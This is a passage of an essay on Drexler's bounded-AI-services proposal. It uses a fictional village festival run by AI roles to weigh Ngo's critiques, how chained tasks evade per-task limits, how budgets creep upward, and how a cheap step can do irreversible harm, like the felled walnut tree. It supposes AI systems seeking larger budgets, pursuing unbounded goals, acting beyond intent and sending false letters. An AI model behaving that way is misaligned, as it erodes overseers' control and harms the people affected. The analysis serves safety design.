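The committee could instead let the software save only a few fixed fields, such as the band's name, its price and whether it arrived on time. That would leave Orsola nowhere to write down a campaign, but it would also discard useful information, such as why the neighbours complained last year. Drexler expects safety and usefulness to conflict here but leaves open how much.

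### People who would rather not be asked

Drexler's design needs people to keep making decisions, and they may not want to. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) describes a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expects firms to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions by itself, perhaps with an unbounded goal like maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

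Even readers who like Drexler's picture have this worry. The blog post *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) says that his report made it plausible that human-level services will arrive well before AI with broader goals, but it still expresses some sympathy with the belief that developers will want such AI at around the same time. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists important questions that he says little about, including under what circumstances people would want agents.

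Drexler has two replies. One is that much of the checking is cheap, because an extra critic needs computing time but no salary. The other, in *The Resource Frame*, is that he has to prove only that some designs stay bounded, because people who think that capable AI must become dangerously autonomous are making a claim about all such systems.

The second reply shows that software can keep a service within bounds, at least in theory, because the festival service is designed to do so. It doesn't show that operators will choose such a design. MJ Rathbun's operator could have reviewed each post before the agent published it, but told the agent to respond without asking. The village committee would have to give up an evening after every round of bookings, and by the third summer it might well tell the software to approve everything under 200 euros.

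### Small tasks in the service of a large aim

Suppose the committee does get tired and hands Orsola's ten-year plan to an overseer, a service that starts other services and checks their results. Each task it starts ends within an hour and costs at most 200 euros. These limits don't restrict the number of tasks, so after *n* tasks the overseer may have spent 200*n* euros.

Ngo raises this problem too. An overseer that carried out complex plans would need to understand the world broadly and run for a very long time. If it had a goal, it could use the bounded services to pursue it. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services, in which case they disagree about whether such a system could compete with a unified one. Ngo doubts it, because many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind to write his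 comments, and he doesn't see how separate services could share that impression. He describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

Language models have changed this argument since 2019. One general model can now play both the impresario and the treasurer, so nobody has to divide the understanding into parts. Drexler takes this as support for his view, since a general model is easy to adapt to a specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems made of many components have become dominant. But a model capable of running the whole festival now plays every role, and only its prompt and permissions make it a treasurer. That makes the powerful side of Ngo's dilemma harder to avoid.

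The obvious remedy is to limit the whole chain as well as each task. The committee could give the overseer a total of 8,000 euros and an end date in September, after which the overseer would need a fresh mandate. One critic in the discussion of *The Open Agency Model* asks what would prevent a developer from putting the same time and budget limits on a single unified agent. Apparently nothing would prevent this. Most of the festival's protection comes from the payment program and the list of addresses, which would still work if Orsola ran everything herself. Separating the roles adds a smaller protection, because the character who wants a huge festival never makes a payment and her plan has to be written down for others to read before anything happens.

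The payment program can enforce a total, but it can't stop people from raising it. Another reader in the same discussion pointed to the strong pressure on every part of such a system to obtain a larger budget. Someone answered that models have good reason to behave, since users will drop one as soon as they find a lie in its logs. The first reader replied that the worry was about the system as a whole, even if its parts were mostly honest. This seems right. The budgets in Orsola's programmes might rise slightly each year because bigger programmes look better on paper, and the committee might approve each increase. After ten years the village would have the festival that a fictional impresario wanted, though nobody had lied or broken a rule.

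### The walnut tree

Orsola's programme needs room for a stage, so the booking program hires a tree surgeon from the price list for 180 euros, and he cuts down a two-hundred-year-old walnut tree. The order is below the spending limit, goes to an approved contractor and takes a single step.

Small steps protect the village only if a later step can repair an earlier one. They also have to be harmless enough that an occasional mistake is tolerable, because over a long enough series mistakes become likely. If each action has a probability *p* of causing irreversible harm, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such harm in *n* actions is

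1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at one in a thousand, this reaches about 50 percent after 700 actions, which a busy service could complete in a day.

The best reply is to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, rather than by cost. The software might make bookings freely, since it could cancel them. Before ordering a tree felled, it could require a named person's signature and then wait a day. The operator could also leave out such actions altogether, which would have been easy here because a music festival rarely needs to have trees felled.

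This works when the irreversible actions are few and easy to recognise. Letters are harder, because the software can't spot a false accusation from Orsola, just as it couldn't spot Pell's false offer. If the committee were willing to, it could hold all her letters for a day and read them before they go out. Kemal's school can't do the same with his replies, because a learner practising haggling needs an answer in a few seconds.
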